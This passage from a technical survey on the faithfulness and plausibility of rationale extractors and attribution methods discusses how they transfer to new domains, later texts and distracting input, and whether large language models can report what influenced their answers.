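Accuracy transfers less well. The table gives accuracy for the first three datasets, macro F1 for OffenseEval, and F1 on the target class for Stormfront and SemEval.

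| Dataset | Plain model | UNIREX, separate encoders | UNIREX, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Yelp | 92.5 | 92.4 | 86.6 |
| Amazon | 91.1 | 89.4 | 81.8 |
| Stormfront | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| OffenseEval | 33.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 |
| SemEval 2018 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 17.4 |

The three models perform almost equally on SST, but on Amazon the shared-encoder version scores nine points lower than the plain model. Its Amazon results also vary by 7.6 points between runs, compared with 0.3 for the plain model. A developer who tested only on SST would conclude that explainability doesn't reduce performance.

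The faithfulness losses probably caused the drop in accuracy. Without them, the separate-encoder version kept an accuracy of 93.3 on Yelp and 90.9 on Amazon. UNIREX with integrated gradients, which also trains with these losses, fell to 77.9 on Amazon. Perhaps the losses make the model less confident when the usual words of film criticism are missing, so it does badly on product reviews that express praise in other words.

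### What the model explains when it reads hate speech

Every method does badly on the three new tasks. On OffenseEval, the macro F1 scores of 33 to 38 are worse than coin flips, which would score at least 40 on a two-label task unless one label covered more than nine tenths of the texts. Scores this low could arise if the evaluation paired "positive" sentiment with the "offensive" label, so that angry posts counted as harmless.

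The faithfulness scores don't depend on whether the model's predictions are correct, because they never use the correct label. Without further training, the model is still a sentiment classifier, and its rationale explains why it classified a post as positive or negative. A moderator would learn little from the highlights about why a post counts as hateful. The experiment shows only that faithfulness can partly generalise to new kinds of text, although Chan and colleagues conclude that it can generalise across tasks.

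The scores on the new tasks are also less impressive next to those of a model that Chan and colleagues trained on randomly highlighted words and tested on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, learned extractor | Comprehensiveness, random words | Sufficiency, learned extractor | Sufficiency, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.319 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.327 |
| Yelp | 0.265 | 0.127 | 0.097 | 0.305 |
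| Amazon | 0.232 | 0.120 | 0.098 | 0.286 |
| Stormfront | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.297 |
| OffenseEval | 0.140 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.249 |
| SemEval 2018 | 0.149 | 0.124 | 0.102 | 0.258 |

The separate-encoder extractor keeps its large advantage in sufficiency on every dataset, but its advantage in comprehensiveness shrinks from 0.148 on SST to between 0.017 and 0.039 on the new tasks. Its highlights still preserve the prediction, but deleting them weakens it little more than deleting random words weakens the other model's prediction.

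Chan and colleagues did not measure plausibility on any of the five new datasets, so the experiment can't show whether people would find the transferred highlights convincing.

### When random words improve too

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, show why a random baseline matters so much here. They trained BERT classifiers on six review datasets, then measured how faithful five attribution methods were on each classifier's own dataset and two others. In many cases the faithfulness scores rose outside the training domain, although the researchers had expected them to drop.

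The table gives normalised sufficiency, where higher is better, for the model trained on Yelp. Scaled attention multiplies each word's attention weight by its gradient.

| Tested on | Random words | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SST | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Integrated gradients are no more faithful than random words on SST, where both score 0.41. Their score rises from 0.25 because the model keeps its prediction more easily on SST whichever words remain. Scaled attention also scores higher, but its lead over random words shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend using an attribution method on new data only if it beats random words there.

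Few methods passed this test convincingly. Scaled attention was the only one that beat random words on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in all twelve pairs of different training and test datasets. Integrated gradients were never more than 0.04 ahead of random words on sufficiency. In the pair that went from musical instruments to groceries, plain attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.22, compared with 0.27 for random words.

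*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) ran a replication with the same datasets. Except on Yelp, scores were better inside the training domain than outside it, which is the pattern Chrysostomou and Aletras had originally expected. Whether raw scores rise or fall in a new domain therefore seems to depend on details of the models. The masked-input problem also gets worse on unfamiliar text, because the model hasn't been trained on the subject or on masked input.

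The highlights show what a model carries over from its training. For a grocery review that begins "Delicious and at a good price", the model trained on groceries highlighted "delicious", while the models trained on music and on instruments highlighted general terms such as "good" and "would recommend". All three highlights may be faithful, because the models learned to rely on different words. A person would probably mark "delicious", so the transferred models' rationales could be less plausible without being less faithful.

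### Select-predict pipelines in new domains

In a select-predict pipeline, the main risk is that the selector misses the evidence in an unfamiliar text, so the predictor receives too little information. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore compared the accuracy of pipelines with that of full-text models of the same kind. HardKuma, the pipeline by Bastings and colleagues, had an F1 score that was not significantly different from the full-text model's in nine of the twelve transfers. The same was true of FRESH in five transfers, and only when the words were selected using scaled attention or DeepLIFT, another attribution formula.

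These counts make the pipelines look safer than they are. With only five runs per model, a significance test can miss a loss of several points. Matching the full-text model also means little when that model does badly, as it did when trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, where its F1 was 41.0 and HardKuma's was 47.2. In absolute terms, FRESH did better than HardKuma in eleven of the twelve transfers, largely because it uses BERT and HardKuma uses an older recurrent network.

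FRESH's worst failure came when it was trained on Yelp and tested on SST. The full-text model had an F1 of 86.8, but FRESH reached only 59.3 with scaled attention and no more than 69.8 with any method. Text length may be the cause, because the predictor was trained on a tenth of each restaurant review and then tested on a fifth of each film snippet, or about four words.

HardKuma sets its own rationale length, and the length it learns in training also carries over to other datasets. It kept 57 percent of the words in SST snippets when trained on SST, but only 14 percent when trained on Yelp.

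### Texts from later years

Language also changes within a domain. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on older texts and tested them on texts from the same period and from two later periods. For example, they trained a misinformation classifier on stories up to May 2019 and tested it on stories up to July 2021. They divided each attribution method's faithfulness score by the score for random words, so a result below 1 is worse than chance.

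On news topics and two sets of Amazon reviews, the classifiers became less accurate over time, but only a few methods' explanations also became less faithful, as measured by sufficiency. Scaled attention was again the most reliable, scoring more than twice as well as random words on Yelp in every period. LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, did not beat random words.

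Scaled attention often highlighted words such as "web", "site" and "published" in older misinformation stories, but "video", "social" and "post" in the latest ones. This suggests that the classifier could respond to newer forms of misinformation without retraining.

Pipelines also mostly held up. With scaled attention, FRESH stayed close to the full-text BERT model on five of the six datasets. But HardKuma's F1 on news topics fell from 85 to 77.

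Zhao and colleagues also came to distrust sufficiency altogether, because DeepLIFT often scored worse on it than input times gradient, yet FRESH was more accurate when trained on DeepLIFT's highlights. On later Yelp reviews, a classifier trained on those highlights reproduced the full-text model's predictions about 80 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for input times gradient. This is a serious reason to doubt the sufficiency score, but it doesn't prove that DeepLIFT is more faithful. A classifier trained on highlights can learn to use fragments that the original model could not interpret, or even learn that the choice of highlighted words encodes the prediction.

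Developers often respond to drift by retraining the model. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested whether explanations made for the old model still apply to the new one, using a detector of fraudulent card payments rather than a text model. The old explanations still identified features that mattered to the new model, but they were consistently less faithful than new ones. A developer who retrains a task model should therefore expect to retrain its extractor too.

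### Distracting sentences

Adding irrelevant material can also make a text unfamiliar. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted one sentence into each test example without changing the correct answer. For instance, they added "The tea looks horrible." to a positive beer review. A pipeline might resist this better than a full-text model, because its selector can leave out the new sentence before the predictor runs.

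The table compares full-text BERT with a pipeline based on Paranjape and colleagues' information bottleneck. Scores are accuracy, except on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, where they are F1.

| Dataset | Full text, original | Full text, with distraction | Pipeline, original | Pipeline, with distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
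| SQuAD | 87.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 |

The pipeline loses fewer points on four of the five datasets, which Chen and colleagues count as greater robustness. But it starts from a lower score on three of those four. With the distraction added, it scores clearly higher only on FEVER and beer reviews, about the same on MultiRC, and lower on SQuAD.

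The pipeline fails on hotel reviews because its selector selects distracting text. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence calling a car dirty or clean, the selector included the adjective 98.5 percent of the time, since those words usually matter in reviews of a hotel's cleanliness. In beer reviews, it included the adjectives from an added sentence about tea only 20.5 percent of the time. The position of the added sentence also matters. On SQuAD, a distracting sentence at the end lowered the pipeline's F1 from 77.1 to 72.1, while one at the beginning lowered it to 40.9.

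Training the selector on human highlights made the pipeline more vulnerable to the distraction. The supervised pipeline was more accurate on normal FEVER texts, at 90.2 percent, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points with the distraction, compared with 5.2 points without supervision. In one version of the test, it selected both the real evidence and the distracting sentence in 77 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the unsupervised pipeline. It had learned to find sentences that resemble evidence, so it also selected the distracting sentence, which was written to look like evidence.

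A jointly trained extractor wouldn't protect its task model in this way, because that model reads the whole text. The study's closest comparison, a full-text model also trained to predict human highlights, lost 14.8 points on FEVER, slightly more than the 12.8 that ordinary BERT lost.

Chen and colleagues improved the pipeline by adding random Wikipedia sentences to the training texts and teaching the selector to ignore them. Accuracy on FEVER with the distraction rose from 82.6 to 87.0, almost the same as the accuracy without it. But *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that added text can change which words a pipeline selects even when its prediction stays the same, and that training for more robust predictions did little to prevent this.

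### Can human highlights improve accuracy elsewhere?

Human highlights rarely make a model more accurate on the dataset they come from. They might still help on other datasets by steering the model away from shortcuts that work only on the original one. To test this, *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained models on SST with an extra loss that pushes the model's rationales towards human ones. It compared three sources of rationales, six versions of the loss and a plain model. The table gives accuracy for some of the combinations.

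| Source of rationales and loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain model) | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| input times gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| UNIREX extractor, absolute error | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 |
| UNIREX extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 |

The highlights made no real difference on SST itself, but those from gradients and attention raised accuracy by one to six points on the other datasets. The largest gain is uncertain because the plain model's accuracy on Movies varied by 6.8 points between runs, though the models trained with highlights were much more consistent.

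UNIREX extractors often reduced accuracy, most severely with cross-entropy, the loss that Chan and colleagues used. One reason may be that a learned extractor can imitate annotators while the task model keeps relying on shortcuts, whereas an attribution formula can match human highlights only if the task model itself changes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that accuracy also fell because they trained these extractors only for plausibility, to save computation. Adding the faithfulness losses may not solve the problem, though, since the full shared-encoder version also lost accuracy on Yelp and Amazon in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

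The same pattern appeared on contrast sets, in which people make small edits to a text that change its correct label. A model passes only if it labels both versions correctly. On IMDB film reviews, the pass rate was 73.9 percent for the plain model, 81.3 percent for attention with absolute error, and 29.3 percent for the UNIREX extractor with cross-entropy, though this last figure had a spread of 33 points.

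Highlighting every word that appears in a published list of sentiment words worked about as well as annotating each snippet individually. Using the list with input times gradient, Joshi and colleagues got 94.1 percent on Yelp and 95.8 percent on Movies. Such lists exist for sentiment but not for most tasks.

They also found that annotators' time improved accuracy on unseen datasets more when spent on highlights than on labels. Metzner and colleagues found that extra labels were the better use of annotators' time for cancer reports, but they tested on the same kind of report they trained on. The two results are compatible if highlights mainly help a model on data outside its training domain.

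The evidence is less clear for the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. When Joshi and colleagues trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, which covers more varied writing, their best method of using highlights raised macro F1 from 46.2 to 55.3. But their model was weak without highlights. The model that Ghasemi Madani and Minervini used for REFER scored 74.8 on MNLI without highlights, and adding them did not improve it. Kamp and colleagues also found that human rationales can help across domains, but inconsistently, depending on the task and the type of model.

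### What REFER kept and what it lost

Evidence on transfer is most complete for REFER, because Ghasemi Madani and Minervini measured its accuracy, faithfulness and, on a small sample, plausibility. They trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI and on HANS, a dataset designed to fool models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" share every word, but neither entails the other. The table compares REFER with and without its explanation losses.

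| Dataset | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with | Comprehensiveness, without | Comprehensiveness, with | Sufficiency, without | Sufficiency, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.5 | 90.3 | 0.243 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.059 |
| MNLI | 74.7 | 74.1 | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.206 | 0.109 |
| HANS | 67.1 | 66.1 | 0.272 | 0.320 | 0.305 | 0.071 |

The faithfulness scores transfer well. Comprehensiveness barely changes between datasets. Sufficiency is worse on MNLI than on e-SNLI, but still much better than without the explanation losses. Accuracy drops by 16 points on MNLI and 24 on HANS both with and without those losses, so they don't cause the drop.

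On HANS, accuracy fell by a point while both faithfulness scores improved. If training on human highlights had taught the model to stop relying on shared words, accuracy should have risen. Better faithfulness scores on unfamiliar data therefore don't show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

To measure plausibility, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini themselves highlighted the evidence in 50 MNLI examples. REFER's AUPRC was 0.445 on these examples, compared with 0.869 on e-SNLI, and its token F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.62. They call this comparable to performance on the original data, which is hard to accept when AUPRC almost halved. REFER's highlights were still much closer to the human ones than those produced without the explanation losses, which had an AUPRC of 0.167. Some of the drop may come from the change of annotators, because e-SNLI's annotators followed unusual rules.

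Fifty examples from one dataset are weak evidence, and much of the newer work on transfer covers other kinds of explanation. For example, *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) evaluates explanations that a model writes in its own words on a large number of unseen datasets. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) gives some indirect support for REFER's result. It finds that the accuracy of language models that learn a task from a few examples correlates strongly with their agreement with human rationales. If the same holds for trained extractors, plausibility will tend to fall on datasets where accuracy falls.

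## Can large generative models supply such rationales?

Large generative models can name the parts of their input that they relied on, but unless developers train them for this, they usually omit parts that mattered or include parts that didn't. Training on the results of reruns makes these statements much more accurate, with little or no loss in answer quality. Researchers have done little to test whether people find the resulting rationales convincing.

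### What changes when the model writes text

A classifier gives each label a probability, so a researcher can delete a word and see how far a label's probability falls. A generative model writes a sequence of tokens, and different parts of that sequence can depend on different words in the prompt. Suppose a model summarises the earlier film review as "The acting is excellent. The story is boring." The rationales for the two sentences are probably "superb" and "dull" respectively. The researcher therefore has to choose which part of the output to explain.

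Measuring the change in output is also harder. The researcher can compute the probability of the original sentence given the altered prompt, but this requires the model's token probabilities. The researcher can also have the model write a new answer and compare it with the old one. This works with any chatbot, but two answers can differ by chance, and a person or another model has to judge whether they mean the same thing.

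Many companies also keep their models' weights closed. Without gradients, outsiders can't compute integrated gradients or train an extractor jointly with the model. They can still delete parts of the prompt and run the model again, but this takes many queries. Highlights can be poor even when the weights are open. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, attention and gradient highlights did worse than random words in about a third of cases.

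Long prompts expose another weakness of highlighting single words. Sun gives the example of checking a claim against a passage, where the evidence is that "Rodney" appears in both. Highlighting each "Rodney" separately doesn't show that the match between them mattered, so some newer methods score pairs of words or phrases.

### Asking the model for its highlights

The easiest approach is to ask the model which words it used. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, did this with ChatGPT on film-review sentiment. In one version of the prompt, ChatGPT scored every word from −1 to 1, and in another it listed only the most important words, apparently about one in five. They tried each version with the explanation either before or after the prediction.

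For the review "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each, "offers" and "rare" 0.5 each, and every other word zero. It then predicted "positive" with a stated confidence of 1.

ChatGPT's highlights did about as well as occlusion and LIME on several faithfulness scores, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They also took much less computation, because ChatGPT produced them in the same response as the prediction. But they often marked different words as important than occlusion and LIME did.

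The equal scores are weak evidence of faithfulness because ChatGPT's stated confidence was too coarse for the usual tests. If the model writes 0.9 both for a whole review and after the researcher deletes "superb", comprehensiveness is zero, even if the deletion affected the model's internal computation. A measure with so many ties barely separates good highlights from bad ones. Huang and colleagues blame the evaluation method more than the model, since people couldn't say how much one missing word changes their confidence either.

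Developers train chat models to give answers that people find helpful, so a model prompted for highlights may have learned to list words that sound like good reasons, even if those words didn't affect its prediction.

### Training a model to name what changed its answer

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) replace word highlights with a simpler task. A model receives a question and some outside information, such as a user's suggestion or a search result, and ends its answer with a line naming what it relied on.

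The test for whether the line is correct follows earlier removal tests, including one by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024). Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney, and the model answers "Sydney". The researcher removes the suggestion and asks four more times. The suggestion counts as influential if the model answers "Sydney" at most once, and as not influential if it does so at least three times, because it would have given that answer anyway. Zhou and colleagues leave out cases with exactly two matches. A suggestion that the model doesn't adopt also counts as not influential.

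A model makes an omission when it fails to name influential information, and a false attribution when it credits information that made no difference. Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always or never credits the suggestion gets 0.50.

Eleven frontier models scored only 0.50 to 0.66 on questions with user suggestions. When a suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the models cited it in 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 percent, but it also cited 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

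The training method, CREDIT, uses the same removal test to correct the model's own responses. The program keeps the model's reasoning and answer and rewrites only the final line. For the Sydney example, the new line credits the user's suggestion and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. If the suggestion made no difference, the line reads "none". The model then trains on these corrected responses, without human labeling. The table gives the results for user suggestions in percent.

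| Model | Omissions, before → after | False attributions, before → after | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Accuracy with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 → 14 | 1 → 14 | 59 → 57 | 87 → 86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 → 6 | 21 → 14 | 67 → 69 | 90 → 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66 → 7 | 14 → 20 | 23 → 23 | 78 → 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56 → 19 | 19 → 12 | 40 → 40 | 74 → 87 |

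Omissions fell sharply in all four models, but false attributions rose in two of them. Before training, Qwen3-8B had avoided false attributions only because it almost always wrote "none". Accuracy barely changed, apart from one gain of 13 points. The training also doesn't make a model less suggestible. The smallest DeepSeek model still got only 23 percent of questions right when the user suggested a wrong answer.

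Balanced accuracy after training was 0.85 to 0.90, but a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89 without any training. This rule is at chance when the test includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, which makes that test harder and more useful. On it, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77, Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82 and the smaller DeepSeek model from 0.64 to 0.74. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels among the training examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at chance overall, so the gain came from the removal test rather than from practice at writing the line.

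Supervising the reasoning instead did not improve the final line that the user reads. Qwen3-8B learned to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning text, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but balanced accuracy for the final line stayed at 0.50.

CREDIT trains and tests with the same kind of removal, which raises a concern similar to the one about UNIREX's scores. But CREDIT keeps the answers and changes the statement about them, whereas UNIREX changes the task model to fit the rationale. Zhou and colleagues also reran the removal test on the trained models. Removing a suggestion leaves an ordinary question rather than a broken sentence, so the masked-input problem hardly arises.

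Removing a suggestion can fail to reveal its influence, as with the repeated "superb" in an earlier example. A suggestion that strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway counts as not influential, even if the model used it.

### Transfer to other kinds of information

The full CREDIT training covers user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. The table shows how Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on different kinds of information depends on what the training covered.

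| Information | In CREDIT's training? | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata | no | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise | no | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | no | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

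A model trained only on user suggestions learned to report that either the user or nothing had influenced its answer, and it became worse at reporting its use of tools. Broader training transferred to reporting the influence of question metadata and claimed expertise, though the gain on metadata shrank from 0.24 to 0.04 when Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts. Reporting of notes in the system prompt, where companies put their own instructions, barely improved.

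CREDIT also helped on longer passages that other researchers wrote to argue for a false answer, raising balanced accuracy from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84. With two conflicting sources in one prompt, balanced accuracy rose from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. But when another AI was the source that decided the answer, the two Qwen models credited it in only 8 to 9 percent of cases.

These results cover only questions with one short answer and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may treat "none" as proof that the answer didn't depend on the sources, and recommend rerunning the model without each source when the stakes are high.

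### Explaining a closed model from outside

CREDIT requires access to the model's weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents ESCI, a method that needs only the model's prompts and responses. For a given sentence in a response, ESCI marks the sentences of the prompt that influenced it.

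ESCI starts by training a surrogate, a small network that learns which prompts and responses belong together. The surrogate gives each pair a number called its energy, which is low for real pairs from the target model and high for false ones. Some false pairs contain responses by people or other models, and others combine fragments of unrelated prompts and responses. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to give each prompt sentence a mask value between 0 and 1 by minimising

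energy(selected sentences, target) − energy(remaining sentences, target) + λ × (sum of mask values)

where the target is the response sentence to explain. The first term favours sentences that fit the target, the second penalises leaving such sentences out, and the third keeps the selection short. Brinner and Zarrieß trained RTP's masks with a similar combination, but they used the classifier's own responses where ESCI uses the surrogate's.

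To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues had language models write short biographies from lists of facts, then write them again from only the selected facts or only the others. An entailment model scored how well each new biography supported the original target sentence. They call the score with only the selected facts sufficiency and the score with only the others comprehensiveness. A good selection has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the reverse of the usual scores. The gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness, and higher is better.

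| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: kept | removed | gap | Gemma 2 9B: kept | removed | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.800 | 0.572 | 0.228 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | 0.714 | 0.425 | 0.289 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.839 | 0.589 | 0.250 |
| Random sentences | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | 0.531 | 0.814 | −0.283 |

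Under the entailment score, ESCI has a larger gap than Llama's own explanation but a smaller gap than Gemma's, although Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI beats the models' own explanations. ESCI does have the larger gap on both models when word-level probabilities or similarity between sentence vectors replace the entailment score. LIME has a larger gap than ESCI on both models under all three measures.

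The scores also look too regular to come from separate experiments. For ESCI and LIME, every "kept" score on Gemma is exactly 0.180 above the Llama score, and every "removed" score is exactly 0.060 above it. Two other methods, string matching and asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, show the same differences to three decimals. The table may contain an error, so the comparison with self-explanations needs repeating.

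Even if the figures are right, the score is still more than half of its maximum after ESCI's selection is removed. Rezaee and colleagues point out that models can fill in missing facts from memory. The entailment score may add to the problem because it ignores the "neutral" option and forces a choice between support and contradiction. A biography that omits the person's birthplace neither supports nor contradicts a sentence about it.

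ESCI's main advantage is that it needs no queries once trained. Training takes 20,000 queries, while LIME needs about 1,000 for each prompt, so ESCI uses fewer in total after about 20 prompts. But developers have to train it separately for each target model and type of task.

### Building attribution into the model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanations fail because ordinary training never prepares a model to be explained. They define an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that its scores predict what happens when someone alters the input or the model's internal variables:

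|actual change in output − change predicted from the scores| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error one is willing to accept. Validity means that the model has trained on the kind of alteration used in the test. Deleting words from the input of an ordinary classifier fails this condition.

Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and learns by masked diffusion. Training replaces random tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals, so the mask token comes to represent missing information. Madsen and colleagues score the prompt's tokens using integrated gradients, with the mask token as the baseline.

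This is a sensible baseline, and Bastings and colleagues' planted-token tests showed how much the choice of baseline matters. But the path from the mask to the real token passes through blends of the two embeddings. In training, each position holds either a mask or a real token, never a blend, although Madsen and colleagues describe the blends as states the model trained on.

Agreement is also not guaranteed for the input scores. In the earlier example, x₁ × x₂ at (1, 2), removing either input lowers the output by 2, but integrated gradients gives each a score of 1. The score therefore doesn't predict the effect of removing the input, even with a familiar baseline. Masking one token at a time would measure that effect directly and would suit this model well, but it would take one run per token.

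The guarantee is stronger for concepts, which are topics such as "gradient descent" or "state elections". Steerling-8B builds its internal vector from the contributions of about 33,700 named concepts, many unnamed ones and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so each part's contribution to an output token's score can be computed exactly. But these contributions describe the model's internal state and don't mark words in the prompt.

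### What the built-in attribution costs

Madsen and colleagues trained matched models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models scale. The module makes up 4 percent of the parameters in a model with eight billion, and would fall below 1 percent in the largest models.

This comparison doesn't measure how much performance is sacrificed for the input attribution, which depends on masked diffusion, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. The paper includes both types of model but measures their losses differently and doesn't claim that either is better. Madsen and colleagues did compromise on the concept module, keeping the unexplained remainder because removing it hurt performance in a smaller test.

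On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent, with a mean of 57.8. The gap was larger after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks and five comparable models had a mean of 45.4. Differences in data and computing power could explain much of the gap, so the results don't show whether the method itself substantially lowers performance. Developers also have to train such a model from scratch, so they can't use the method to explain a model already in use.

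### Are these learned extractors, and do people find them plausible?

ESCI's interpreter is a learned extractor in the earlier sense, except that it scores sentences instead of words. It isn't jointly trained, because the target model never changes. It is most similar to L2E, which trains a network to imitate an attribution algorithm. Like RTP, CREDIT trains one network to produce both the answer and the attribution, but it attributes answers to whole sources without highlighting any text. Steerling-8B applies a fixed formula to a model trained to suit that formula, so it is more like saliency guided training. Prompted highlights involve no extractor training.

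None of the four studies shows that people find the highlighted words convincing. Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's highlights with those of other methods, and Zhou and colleagues leave a user study to future work. Madsen and colleagues did recruit people, but they judged the names of concepts, not the highlighted words in a prompt. Eight annotators saw a list of words typical of a concept and rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

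Rezaee and colleagues measured what they call plausibility by comparing ESCI with other language models. On everyday questions, the other model gave ESCI's top sentence one of its two highest scores 64 to 75 percent of the time. Some of their printed examples have only two sentences in the prompt, so either sentence would be in the top two.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for human judgement, and it can penalise a faithful answer. One user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", and ended with "Explain like I'm five." GPT-4o mini replied with a story about a box of cookies. For one sentence of the reply, ESCI gave 82 percent of the weight to the request for a simple explanation, while Gemini gave 80 percent to the question. GPT-4o mini might never have mentioned cookies without that request, so ESCI's choice may be more faithful, even if a reader might prefer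 Gemini's.
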